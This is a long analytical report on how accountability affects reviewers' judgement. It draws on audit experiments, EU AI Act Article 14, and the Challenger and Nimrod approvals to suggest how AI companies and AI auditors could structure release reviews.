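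There is a case for requiring reasons only for overrides when people ignore advice that is better than their own judgement. The West Point results suggest that people do this, so making overrides slightly harder might improve decisions. However, while requiring a reason to dismiss a machine's safety alarm makes a dangerous release less likely, requiring one to raise an alarm the machine did not raise makes it more likely. A company could therefore reasonably require reasons for dismissing alarms and make raising them as easy as possible.

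*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a documented reason for agreement as well as for disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements to detect rubber-stamping. Requiring a reason for both makes agreeing as much work as disagreeing, but it need not improve judgement. Hoffmann and colleagues found that having to explain their judgements made people no more accurate, and a reviewer who has to justify a hundred agreements a week will probably start to copy her own wording or let an AI write it. Auditing a random sample requires less writing and still gives reviewers reason to expect that someone may question any of their agreements. No experiment appears to have compared these arrangements.

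Any benefit may also fade. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions to a risk-assessment tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier practices. Most laboratory experiments last only an hour or two, too short to detect such a change, so a company would need to repeat its audits to detect one.

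### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used for recruitment and some kinds of biometric identification, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of what the Act calls "automation bias".

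Under the Act, these duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. EU legislators have since postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products regulated by other EU safety laws. Article 14 concerns people who oversee a high-risk system in use. It does not cover someone who decides whether to release a general-purpose model, because the Act sets separate duties for those models.

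Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025) object in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that requiring awareness does not address the causes of the bias, which include the system's design and the conditions in which people use it. They also point out that the duty falls mainly on providers, although the organisation using a system controls many of those conditions, such as how many cases each person has to check. Ben Green (2022) argued more broadly that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms work in practice as rubber stamps.

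The experiments partly support these objections. Skitka's students knew that their aid made mistakes but still followed most of its wrong directives. Kupfer and colleagues' warning led people to check more but not to choose better. However, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports experiments in which a warning made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. In one experiment, the researchers told some people how often the system was wrong and others how often it was right. So the content of a warning may matter, and a specific error rate could be more useful than a general reminder to be careful. But *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas, 2026) describes mixed results for measures against over-reliance in general. Some appear to increase over-reliance by implying that the AI suits the task better than it does.

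Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. It may therefore not protect people in some of the settings where a false match would harm them most.

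*Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) reports another experiment from the NASA programme, which tested whether a second person helps. Two-person crews missed unflagged events and followed wrong directives as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. However, the crew members shared a task and could leave the checking to each other, whereas Article 14 requires separate verification. The value of the second check may depend on whether the second person can see that a colleague has already confirmed the match.

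## Financial auditors and the reviewers above them

Financial auditors examine a company's accounts and give an opinion on whether they present its finances fairly. More senior colleagues routinely review the auditors' work before the company may use that opinion. Researchers have run accountability experiments with practising auditors, whose job is closer to approving AI systems than most laboratory tasks are.

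### How a firm reaches an opinion

Kent, Arnold and Schmee describe the traditional chain of review. Junior staff carry out a procedure, such as comparing a sample of invoices with the sales ledger. They record the evidence in working papers, reach a conclusion and hand the papers to a senior, who reviews them before they go to a manager. An engagement partner leads the team, though the audit opinion carries the firm's signature. *Form AP, Auditor Reporting of Certain Audit Participants* (2016), a guide from the industry body CAQ, explains that US standards define the engagement partner as the team member with primary responsibility for the audit.

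The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, requires firms to name the partner responsible for each audit on a public form. The PCAOB's *Disclosure of Engagement Partner and Certain Other Participants* gives transparency and accountability as the reasons. According to Schneider Downs, an accounting firm, the form is normally due by the 35th day after the audit report first appears in a filing with the securities regulator. Investors therefore learn the partner's name after the opinion, but the partner knows from the start that the name will be public, so this is pre-decisional accountability.

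Before the client may use the report, a second partner or someone of equivalent standing has to agree to its release. Under PCAOB's *AS 1220*, the US standard on engagement quality review, this reviewer must be independent of the client and know enough to have led the audit herself. She may come from outside the firm. She may not have led either of the two preceding audits, although the PCAOB exempts some small firms from this rule. She reads documents, questions the team and evaluates its most important judgements, but she must not make decisions for it, and the engagement partner remains responsible for the audit. She may approve the report only if she knows of none of these deficiencies:

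- the team did not obtain enough appropriate evidence;
- the team reached an inappropriate overall conclusion;
- the report is not appropriate in the circumstances;
- the firm is not independent of the client.

The PCAOB has amended four paragraphs of the standard, effective 15 December 2026, but it has not changed the paragraph that makes the client wait for the second approval.

This reviewer has more power than many deployment reviewers, because the report cannot go out without her approval. But she depends heavily on what the team writes down and tells her. Under the standard, she should consider significant risks that she identifies herself as well as those the team found, but she does not have to repeat the team's tests. Her position is much like that of someone who reads only the test conversations that an AI has selected.

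The reviewer's record must let an experienced auditor from outside the team understand what she did, but the standard explicitly requires her reasons only if she withholds approval. If she approves, it requires the date. This has the same drawback as requiring reasons only from people who override a machine.

### Biases that more effort can and cannot correct

A second reviewer, or the prospect of one, may correct only some of the team's mistakes. *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability* (Kennedy, 1993) proposed a way to predict which ones. Kennedy expected accountability to reduce "strategic" biases, which arise because people decide that further thought is not worth the trouble. Someone who has to justify a judgement gains more from thinking about it. Kennedy expected accountability to do little about "data-related" biases, which arise from how people use the information they have,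 however hard they try, because having to explain a judgement does not change what a person knows or remembers.

Kennedy tested one bias of each kind on MBA students and professional auditors. The strategic bias was the recency effect, in which the latest evidence has too much influence. Accountability eliminated it among the students. The auditors did not show it, and she suspected that constant review at work had already given them careful habits.

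Not all auditors avoid the recency effect. Ashton and Kennedy (2002), in *Eliminating recency with self‐review*, found it when staff auditors made going-concern judgements, which assess whether a company can stay in business. The effect disappeared when the auditors used a simple technique to review their own work. The Dutch regulators who judged the bankruptcy case also showed a recency effect, although they too work where people answer for their decisions.

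The data-related bias Kennedy studied was the curse of knowledge, in which people cannot disregard what they have already learned. An auditor who knows that a company went bankrupt may find it hard to judge how its prospects would have looked a year earlier. Accountability did not reduce this bias in either students or auditors. Kennedy published further experiments in 1995 and got the same result with both groups in going-concern evaluations and in analytical review, in which auditors compare a client's figures with the figures they would expect.

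A third experiment in that series did eliminate the bias by having participants explain why a particular outcome might not occur. *Debiasing the curse of knowledge and audit judgement* (Reeve, Holmes and colleagues, 2001) found that relevant experience reduced the bias among auditors in the Sydney office of a large firm, who were evaluating a client's internal controls. Kennedy's auditors showed the bias despite being professionals, so the experience may need to fit the task closely.

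An AI company is prone to the curse of knowledge whenever it reviews a past approval. If criminals have used a model for fraud, the investigating committee will probably think the warning signs were more obvious at the time than they were. Making the committee justify its findings is unlikely to correct this. The committee might do better if it first wrote down how the same test results could have preceded a harmless release.

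Kennedy's two categories do not cover every bias. Extra thought made the dilution effect worse among the students who judged Robert and David, so a company cannot assume that accountability will do no harm.

### Leaning towards an option before choosing it

People can also distort evidence before they commit to a decision, which psychologists call predecisional distortion. When choosing between two options, they tend to read new information as supporting the one they currently favour, which strengthens their preference. A reviewer who slightly favours release after three test results may read an ambiguous fourth as reassuring, and then approach the fifth with more confidence than the evidence justifies.

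In *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons*, Russo, Meloy and Wilks (2000) looked for this distortion in two professions. The participants were 90 KPMG auditors and 76 salespeople from a drug company, according to a press release from INFORMS, which published the study (*Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest –Sometimes– Says Study of Two Professions*, 2000). The researchers expected less distortion from auditors, who can face legal liability for a biased audit, than from salespeople, who need conviction to persuade buyers.

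Each person made three decisions. The auditors chose which of two clients to give priority, the salespeople chose which of two doctors to visit, and everyone chose a dry cleaner and a restaurant for a business dinner. The auditors distorted information significantly less than the salespeople, but both groups distorted it substantially, and only a little less in professional decisions than in the others.

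Accountability similar to review by a supervisor somewhat reduced the salespeople's distortion but did not reduce the auditors'. The researchers thought the auditors behaved as if they were always accountable. Kennedy had explained her auditors' lack of a recency effect in a similar way, and the airline pilots' result could be explained this way too. The explanation is plausible, but it can account for almost any null result among professionals. Testing it would require professionals who believed that nobody would ever review their work.

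These results are less reassuring about private hunches than the experiment on political opinions was. Its participants wrote about familiar controversies, while the auditors and salespeople interpreted new information, which is closer to what a release reviewer does.

Higher-level reviewers may not notice the distortion. People seem unaware of it, so they sincerely believe their conclusions, and a supervisor may lack the knowledge to tell where a subordinate misread the evidence. The way the bias works suggests that a company could reduce the problem by having someone assess each test result separately, before anyone knows which conclusion the others support, but these experiments did not test this.

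### Learning what a superior thinks

A reviewer's initial view may come from her boss. Wilks (2002), in *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, studied this when audit firms were starting to review work as it happened instead of after it was complete, so subordinates were hearing their superiors' views earlier. In a going-concern task, some auditors learned the partner's view before they evaluated the evidence and others learned it afterwards.

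Auditors who heard the partner's view before assessing the evidence rated individual items as more consistent with that view than auditors who heard it afterwards, and their final judgements agreed with it more. Both groups knew the partner's view before giving their final judgements, so a simple wish to please cannot explain the difference. Some of the extra agreement seems to have come from how the first group interpreted the evidence.

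In a second experiment, Wilks tested whether auditors foresee this. The auditors expected subordinates to agree with their superiors, but did not expect them to agree more if they learned the superior's view earlier. So when a head of product mentions early on that a model looks ready, both the head of product and the reviewer may believe that the reviewer is still reading the results with an open mind.

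*The impact of hierarchical distance on the level of predecisional distortion* is a dissertation that followed up this work at one large firm's offices in Australia and South Korea. It found the distortion only between subordinates and superiors. The distortion was weaker in South Korea, which was unexpected because the culture there puts more emphasis on hierarchy. Interviews suggested that the South Korean auditors might think less of their supervisors' expertise. A second study supported this explanation. In it, the distortion was strongest when the superior was clearly an expert and did not occur when there were signs that the superior lacked expertise.

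The dissertation concludes that the distortion may be less harmful than earlier researchers had thought and may even make audits more efficient. Following an expert is often sensible, but a reviewer who adopts the expert's interpretation of the evidence does not give the company a second opinion. An engagement quality reviewer may be better protected from this distortion than a junior auditor, because the partner whose work she reviews is of similar rank. For the same reason, an AI company might choose a deployment reviewer who does not report to the person who wants the release. It could also ask managers not to share their opinion of the test results until the reviewer has recorded hers.

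An organisation can also contain several audiences with different ideas of a good argument. In *Do the Right Thing*, the advertising staff first judged 12 advertisements privately, then used research data to predict how much consumers would like each one. Accountable researchers and account managers relied more on the data than colleagues who were not accountable, but accountable creative staff relied on it less. Brown attributes this to each group emphasising what the people it felt answerable to would accept. Researchers and account managers tend to have supervisors who value analysis, while creative departments value empathy and personal judgement.

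Accountability also made the staff more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate. In an AI company, safety researchers might put more weight on an alarming test when they expect to justify themselves to other safety researchers, and product staff might put more weight on enthusiastic users. Telling both groups they are accountable could then make them disagree more. Having them answer to the same committee would help, although they may still care more about what their own colleagues think.

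### Justified warnings that uncover nothing

Auditors also have to act on their doubts. Their profession requires "professional scepticism", which means having a questioning mind and assessing evidence critically. But additional tests take time and irritate clients, and most discrepancies turn out to have an innocent explanation.

*The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Jackson and colleagues, 2016) examined whether supervisors value scepticism that finds nothing. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment in a paper with the same main title. The first experiment involved 96 audit seniors from one international firm, and the second involved 89 from two firms. The seniors rated an imaginary subordinate, Sam, who was auditing the revenue of a sporting-goods division. In the 2019 version, revenue had risen by 7 per cent although the division had lost about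 a fifth of its employees and production space. Sam investigated this and went well over budget.

Every senior read that the division had moved some of its work overseas. Some also read that its revenue figures were correct, and others that it had recorded revenue too early, which is a misstatement. Sam's evidence and behaviour were otherwise the same. The seniors rated Sam's performance from −5 to +5, where 0 meant "met expectations". The 2016 figures are for seniors whom Sam had kept informed during the investigation, as in the 2019 version.

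| Average rating | No misstatement found | Misstatement found |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.69 | 3.18 |
| 2019, no explanation in the budget file | 1.63 | 3.17 |
| 2019, explanation in the budget file | 1.67 | 3.35 |

The overall gap in 2019 was 1.6 points, or nearly one standard deviation. Seniors gave Sam much less credit for the same work when it uncovered nothing, although they still rated it above expectations. Neither experiment included a version in which Sam ignored the discrepancy, so they do not show that ignoring it would have earned a better rating. But the 2016 study also found that auditors expect their superiors to judge scepticism by its results, which could discourage them from investigating.

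The gap has been hard to close. More consultation between Sam and the senior raised the ratings in 2016 but did not effectively reduce the gap, and neither did stronger support from the client's audit committee. In 2019, half of the seniors saw a note in the budget file that described the discrepancy, cited the relevant standards and explained the additional tests. The note made almost no difference to the ratings. Brazel and colleagues had used Kennedy's framework and assumed that supervisors needed a reminder of Sam's reasons. They now suggest that supervisors may not be putting in enough effort, in which case making them accountable for their ratings might help.

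Rewarding auditors for skepticism can make them less skeptical. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, a working paper, describes an experiment in which 112 audit seniors read that they had recently done justified but fruitless extra work. Half read that they had received a good evaluation for it, and half a middling one. They then encountered a new minor, moderate or severe discrepancy. Those with the good evaluation were less likely to investigate. They recognised that the severe discrepancies conflicted with the client's claims, but were less willing to tell their manager about them. They seem to have regarded the good evaluation as luck that was unlikely to happen again.

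NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021) describes two more experiments from the published version. In the first, 36 auditors reacted to a reward as the seniors had, but 52 graduate students became more willing to investigate. This suggests that auditors learn at work not to expect such rewards. In the second, 71 students investigated more when they read that their supervisor consistently supported justified scepticism. The researchers therefore recommend consistent support, but students who had not yet learned to distrust a reward may be easier to encourage than working auditors.

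### Red-teamers whose warnings delay a release

A red-teamer can easily end up in Sam's position. She sees signs that a model might help people attack computer networks and asks for two more weeks of tests. The tests find nothing, the launch is late, and her manager remembers the delay. If each of her warnings is justified but has only a 10 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of her first ten are wrong is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. In the auditors' experiment, 26 per cent of participants had never found a material misstatement, so a long run without a discovery is not in itself a sign of poor judgement.

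The red-teamer may be in a worse position than Sam. An auditor can often establish whether a revenue figure was right, but a red-teamer's warning may prevent the harm that would have proved it correct, so her colleagues may see only the downsides of acting on it.

A company could avoid much of the outcome effect by rating a red-teamer's warning when she files it, before anyone knows what further tests will show. The assessor would judge whether the evidence justified asking for those tests. Neither of Brazel's experiments tried this, but a result that does not yet exist cannot influence the assessor. Someone would still have to check later that her warnings were right more often than chance, or she could earn good ratings for well-written false alarms. The audit researchers also point out that firms usually teach scepticism with cases that contain a misstatement. Training for red-teamers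 could include justified investigations that found nothing, so that managers learn to expect them.

### How far AI audits resemble financial ones

A US public company pays the firm that audits it, and an AI developer typically pays an outside evaluator or gives it free access to a model. Either auditor may worry about losing future work. But the law requires the public company to be audited, so it can replace its auditor but must still have one. An AI developer that commissioned an audit voluntarily can choose not to commission another. An AI auditor may therefore risk more by criticizing its client than a financial auditor would, even if their fees are similar.

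Financial auditors are also inspected themselves. IFAC, the international accountancy federation, summarises a 2015 survey in which auditors' answers indicated that PCAOB inspections and reviews of working papers increased their scepticism, while tight time budgets and excessive documentation reduced it. The survey relied on self-reports, but it suggests that an AI auditor needs to answer to someone other than the client. Auditors of general-purpose AI models generally have no equivalent of the PCAOB.

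AI auditors have less settled standards to apply than financial auditors do. Accounting rules specify when a company may record revenue, whereas experts still disagree about which test results show that a model is safe enough to release. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) examines one way around this, in which an outsider checks whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. This gives the auditor something definite to check, but a developer with weak rules could pass easily. Checking against published procedures can also encourage box-ticking.

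*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) recommends that auditors use secure access to non-public information to verify developers' claims and assess their systems and practices against relevant standards. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the developer. Readers could see from a published level how much an auditor was able to examine. A financial auditor can decline to give an opinion if a client withholds important evidence, and an AI auditor with limited access to a model should likewise be free to conclude that she cannot tell whether it is safe.

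Both kinds of auditor inevitably know what the client wants, so they can't work for an audience whose views are unknown, as participants did in the 1989 experiment. But an auditor can choose when to read the client's arguments. Developers often supply their own safety analysis with their test results, and an auditor who reads the analysis first may interpret the results to fit it, as Wilks's auditors did with the partner's view. A client is not a superior, and the dissertation found distortion only towards superiors, so the same effect may not occur. Still, it takes little extra effort to assess the raw results before reading the developer's analysis.

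AI auditing firms could adopt the second partner's review with few changes. A colleague who did not work on the audit, and who did not lead the previous two, would have to approve the report before the developer could use it. The firm could require her to give reasons whether she approves or refuses, which would avoid the one-sided record that the US standard permits. A small firm may not have enough qualified people for this, but the US standard allows an outside reviewer, so two small firms could review each other's reports. They would need to guard against leniency, for example by having a third firm re-examine a random sample.

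## Safety approvals for the Challenger launch and the Nimrod aircraft

A second signature adds little if the signer has not examined the work. Official inquiries have examined two approvals that ended in deaths, and in both cases somebody had written down the danger beforehand. In January 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds later, killing its crew of seven. In September 2006 a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence and an outside adviser had signed off the aircraft's safety documents.

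### What Thiokol and NASA had already signed

Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping at the joints between segments of Challenger's booster rockets. Cold rubber is harder and takes longer to close a gap. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the rockets' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, compared sealing a joint with it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. In an earlier memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, he had warned that Thiokol could lose a flight unless it gave the joint top priority.

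According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, NASA had since 1982 classed the O-rings as parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After one seal failed in 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a constraint on further launches. He then waived it six times in a row, and the officials who ran the final readiness review did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

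On 9 January 1986 Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, certified in writing that Challenger's boosters were ready. He and Mulloy signed a further endorsement on 15 January. Neither document mentioned the O-ring problem, nor did anything else in several inches of readiness paperwork. Thiokol and NASA had therefore committed to the launch before anyone had seen a forecast of freezing weather.

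### The evening of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at lift-off. On earlier flights, the O-rings had never been colder than 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's engineers in Utah were alarmed, and Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, asked them to prepare a recommendation. He wanted engineers rather than programme managers to make the decision.

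At 5:45 pm Florida time, Thiokol raised its concerns with Marshall by telephone. Judson Lovingood of Marshall thought the company was recommending a delay, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought it was only raising questions that needed looking into. Lovingood suggested alerting the next level of NASA's management, but Reinartz decided not to.

A larger teleconference began at 8:45 pm. Thiokol's engineers presented their charts, and Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F. When Mulloy asked for his view, Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice. Mulloy replied that the data did not change NASA's reasons for accepting the joint. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. At some point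 that night, Mulloy also complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April.

Marshall's side also argued on technical grounds that cold could not be the only cause of the leaks, because soot had leaked past a seal on a flight launched at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the flight launched at 53°F had leaked far more, but when someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he had no data to do so.

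Thiokol's team then asked for five minutes in private and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson used a sketch and photographs of the soot to argue against launching, and stopped when they felt nobody was listening. Mason asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without polling the engineers.

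At about 11 pm Kilminster read out the case for launching. He conceded that cold was a concern but called the data inconclusive. The managers reasoned that the first O-ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far, and that the second would seal if the first did not. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Marshall wanted the recommendation in writing, so Kilminster signed and faxed it at about 11:45 pm.

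The table shows when people took each position and what they knew by then about the wishes of others.

| Time | Who | Position | What they knew of others' wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 15 January | Kilminster, then also Mulloy | Boosters ready (in writing) | NASA had scheduled the launch |
| 27 January, 5:45 pm | Thiokol's engineers | Delay, as Lovingood understood them | NASA planned to launch next morning |
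| From 8:45 pm | Lund and Kilminster | No launch below 53°F | Marshall had not yet responded to the 53°F limit |
| After Lund's charts | Mulloy and Hardy | Data do not justify that limit | Thiokol opposed the launch |
| 10:30 to 11 pm | Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Wiggins | Launch | Marshall had rejected Thiokol's reasoning |
| 11:45 pm | Kilminster | Launch (in writing) | Marshall wanted a signed rationale |

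Tetlock's model predicts that people who have taken a position will defend it ("defensive bolstering"), but Lund and Kilminster abandoned theirs within hours. Perhaps they changed their position to suit an important audience once they knew what it wanted. Kilminster was also returning to what he had signed on 9 January, however, so his reversal could equally be called a defence of that earlier commitment. The model can explain the evening either way, so the evening is a poor test of it.

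### Proving that a launch is unsafe

Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that its boosters were ready. That evening he had to prove instead that they would fail, and he could not. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved it. An engineer who predicted that all the joints would fail would have been wrong, because five of them held even on Challenger.

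Marshall's managers also spent a long time challenging the advice against launching, but asked only once whether anyone disagreed with the advice to launch. Hardy testified that anyone could have spoken. Boisjoly was still on the line, but he thought that he had done all he could and that management had the right to decide after hearing him. Inviting objections is a weak safeguard when the people who disagree have just lost the argument in front of their own bosses.

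McDonald kept arguing with the NASA managers beside him. He said that if something went wrong, he would not want to tell a board of inquiry that he had approved a launch at a temperature the boosters were not qualified for. So before the launch he expected to be held accountable, but the decision was not his.

At about 5 am Mulloy and Reinartz told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it. Lucas saw the signed fax, which gave a conclusion and some reasons for it but not the names or arguments of the people who still disagreed. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. The more senior officials who made the final decision heard nothing about the dispute. A written approval like Thiokol's can make a contested decision look settled to people who did not take part in the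 discussion.

On the morning of the Challenger launch, ice had formed on the pad, and Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure that the launch was safe. Rockwell's division president meant this as a recommendation not to fly. NASA's programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, noted that Rockwell had not asked him to stop and went ahead. The commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous and NASA's response questionable, though the ice did not cause the accident. Reviewers who object should write that explicitly, and managers who get a qualified answer should ask whether it is an objection.

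### Diane Vaughan's account

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed this emphasis in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses. She argued that the mistake had developed over years, and that the managers mostly followed NASA's rules and did not knowingly risk the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

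Vaughan called the process the normalisation of deviance. Engineers at Thiokol and Marshall found damage to the O-rings that the design did not allow for, analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The next time they found damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Each decision looked reasonable beside the last one, so nobody ever had to approve the whole departure from the design at once. By January 1986 the people on the call all believed that the joint was tolerable, and Boisjoly's photographs did not meet their shared standard of proof.

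Some of the testimony to the commission supports her. Aldrich searched the readiness reviews and found one that gave figures for the erosion. A later review only referred back to it, and after that the reports noted only that erosion had happened again and was not a concern. The booster project did not log the erosion as an anomaly, so it never triggered the reports required for anomalies. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which ran its own inquiry, likewise put more weight on poor technical decisions over several years than on poor communication on a single night.

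Witnesses disagreed about the pressure that night. Boisjoly felt it strongly, but Mason said Marshall's remarks made little difference to him, and Hardy thought the discussion was much like many others before a flight. Vaughan's account better explains why Hardy found a 53°F limit so strange, but it is weaker on why Lund changed his mind in half an hour, when the main thing he had learned was what Marshall thought. Pressure and normalisation are compatible explanations, but they suggest different remedies. A company worried about pressure would keep its reviewers from learning what the customer wants, while one worried about normalisation would periodically ask someone new to judge an accepted fault as if it had just appeared.

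### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Nimrod's safety case was meant to find hazards in an aircraft that had been in service since 1969. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, did the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

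The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. He believed a competent safety case would have identified this risk and prevented the accident. However, the people who wrote the actual safety case widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

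That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. Haddon-Cave traced the design flaws to three changes, made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. The last added permanent equipment for refuelling in the air, so earlier flights could not show that the aircraft was safe with it. An AI company would make the same mistake if it counted a model's trouble-free months before a major update as evidence about the updated version.

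The assumption also changed what people looked for. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that Haddon-Cave described the work as archaeology. Staff dug up old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe, when they should have been looking for gaps in its safety. BAE Systems had nevertheless listed the fire risk from the duct as Hazard H73, but left it "Open" and "Unclassified". It left 40 per cent of all hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified.

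Three organisations then let the work through:

- BAE Systems gave its customer the impression in 2004 that the task was complete and, Haddon-Cave found, deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open.
- The ministry's project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully. It later classed H73 as "Tolerable".
- QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of the reports.

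BAE Systems responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could examine it, and Haddon-Cave and the coroner disagreed about where the fuel came from. But uncertainty about the cause does not excuse people who signed reports they had not read. George Baber, who led the ministry's team, told the inquest that the hazard assessment contained mistakes, Army Technology reported.

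A UK Ministry of Defence procedure distinguishes three ways of signing a safety case report. Someone who agrees the report states that, as far as she knows, it fairly represents the situation. Someone who endorses it states that it meets policy and good practice, and someone who authorises it accepts responsibility for issuing it. These distinctions are useful, but a person who knows very little can still truthfully agree a report. The form would be more informative if it also recorded what she had read.

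Another audit might not have caught the problem either. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces Haddon-Cave's list of common faults, which includes audits that examine how a team produced a safety case but not whether the result is any good. Such audits are a weak form of process accountability, because an auditor can confirm that the meetings took place and the reports exist without finding out whether anyone thought about hazard H73.

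### Do safety cases encourage confirmation bias?

The Nimrod became the main example in a dispute about whether safety cases are a good idea at all, which also matters for the safety arguments that some AI developers now write. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. The engineer Nancy Leveson worries about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone who has to show that a system is safe will look for signs that it is, while an engineer who has to show how it could kill people will search the same files for hazards.

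Confirmation bias may also spread to the regulator. In an online discussion among safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson as suggesting that regulators slip into the mindset of the people presenting the evidence and stop acting as adversaries. In reply, Peter Ladkin asked in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014) why engineers who certify civil aircraft do not suffer badly from the same bias. White, who had written several safety cases, accepted in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014) that a writer sets out to argue that the system is safe, but questioned whether that counts as bias.

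White has a point, since a lawyer can argue one side without being deceived about the other. One-sided argument becomes a problem when nobody argues the other side or when the writer leaves out their own doubts. Ladkin's question is less persuasive because the absence of obvious bias is weak evidence. Wilks's auditors underestimated a similar bias, and an aircraft certifier might too.

*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* gives a more substantial reply. Its author, Peter Wilkinson, had helped develop the safety-case rules for North Sea oil platforms, so he was defending a system he had worked on. He accepted that confirmation bias matters, and argued that this is why British and Australian offshore regulators challenge each safety case so rigorously. He complained that Leveson neglected the regulator's role and relied too heavily on the Nimrod, which he considered a seriously flawed example.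 He also said that fixed rules have a similar weakness, because they imply that anyone who follows them will be safe.

A safety case can also list specific reasons why each of its claims might be false, with each reason either answered or marked as unresolved. A challenger can then start with the weakest points instead of having to find them.

On paper, the Nimrod had both remedies, since QinetiQ was there to provide independent advice and BAE Systems had recorded H73 as an open hazard. Neither helped, because QinetiQ did not read the reports and the people who handed them over did not point out what was unfinished. There was also plenty of questioning before the Challenger launch, but most of it was directed at the people who wanted to stop. Wilkinson's reply therefore works only if the person questioning the decision reads the evidence, can withhold approval, and tests the claim that the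 system is safe at least as hard as the claim that it is not.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but bringing them in-house, making them more focused and renaming them "risk cases", so that writers would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. According to a statement by Haddon-Cave, the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. A new name alone will probably not change much, because a team that still expects approval for every case it submits has the same reason to look for reassuring evidence.

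Research has not settled the dispute. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety cases, say some of the criticisms rest on false premises but consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports an experiment on whether the notation people use affects the structure of their argument, which is a narrower question than whether outside challenge corrects bias. Wilkinson cites a 2003 review for the British regulator that found good support for the view that safety cases improve how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never before examined their operations so systematically. But the review covered perceived benefits, and Wilkinson concedes that it is hard to prove a safety case prevented an accident.

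### Two disasters chosen for their outcome

People study Challenger and the Nimrod because both ended in disaster, which limits what anyone can infer from them. Suppose that managers overrule a worried engineer before 900 of 1,000 launches, and that 1 per cent of launches fail either way. Nine of the ten failures would then follow an overruled warning. Someone who read only the ten accident reports would conclude that overruling engineers causes accidents, although here it makes no difference. To find out whether it does, they would also need to know how often managers overruled engineers before launches that went well.

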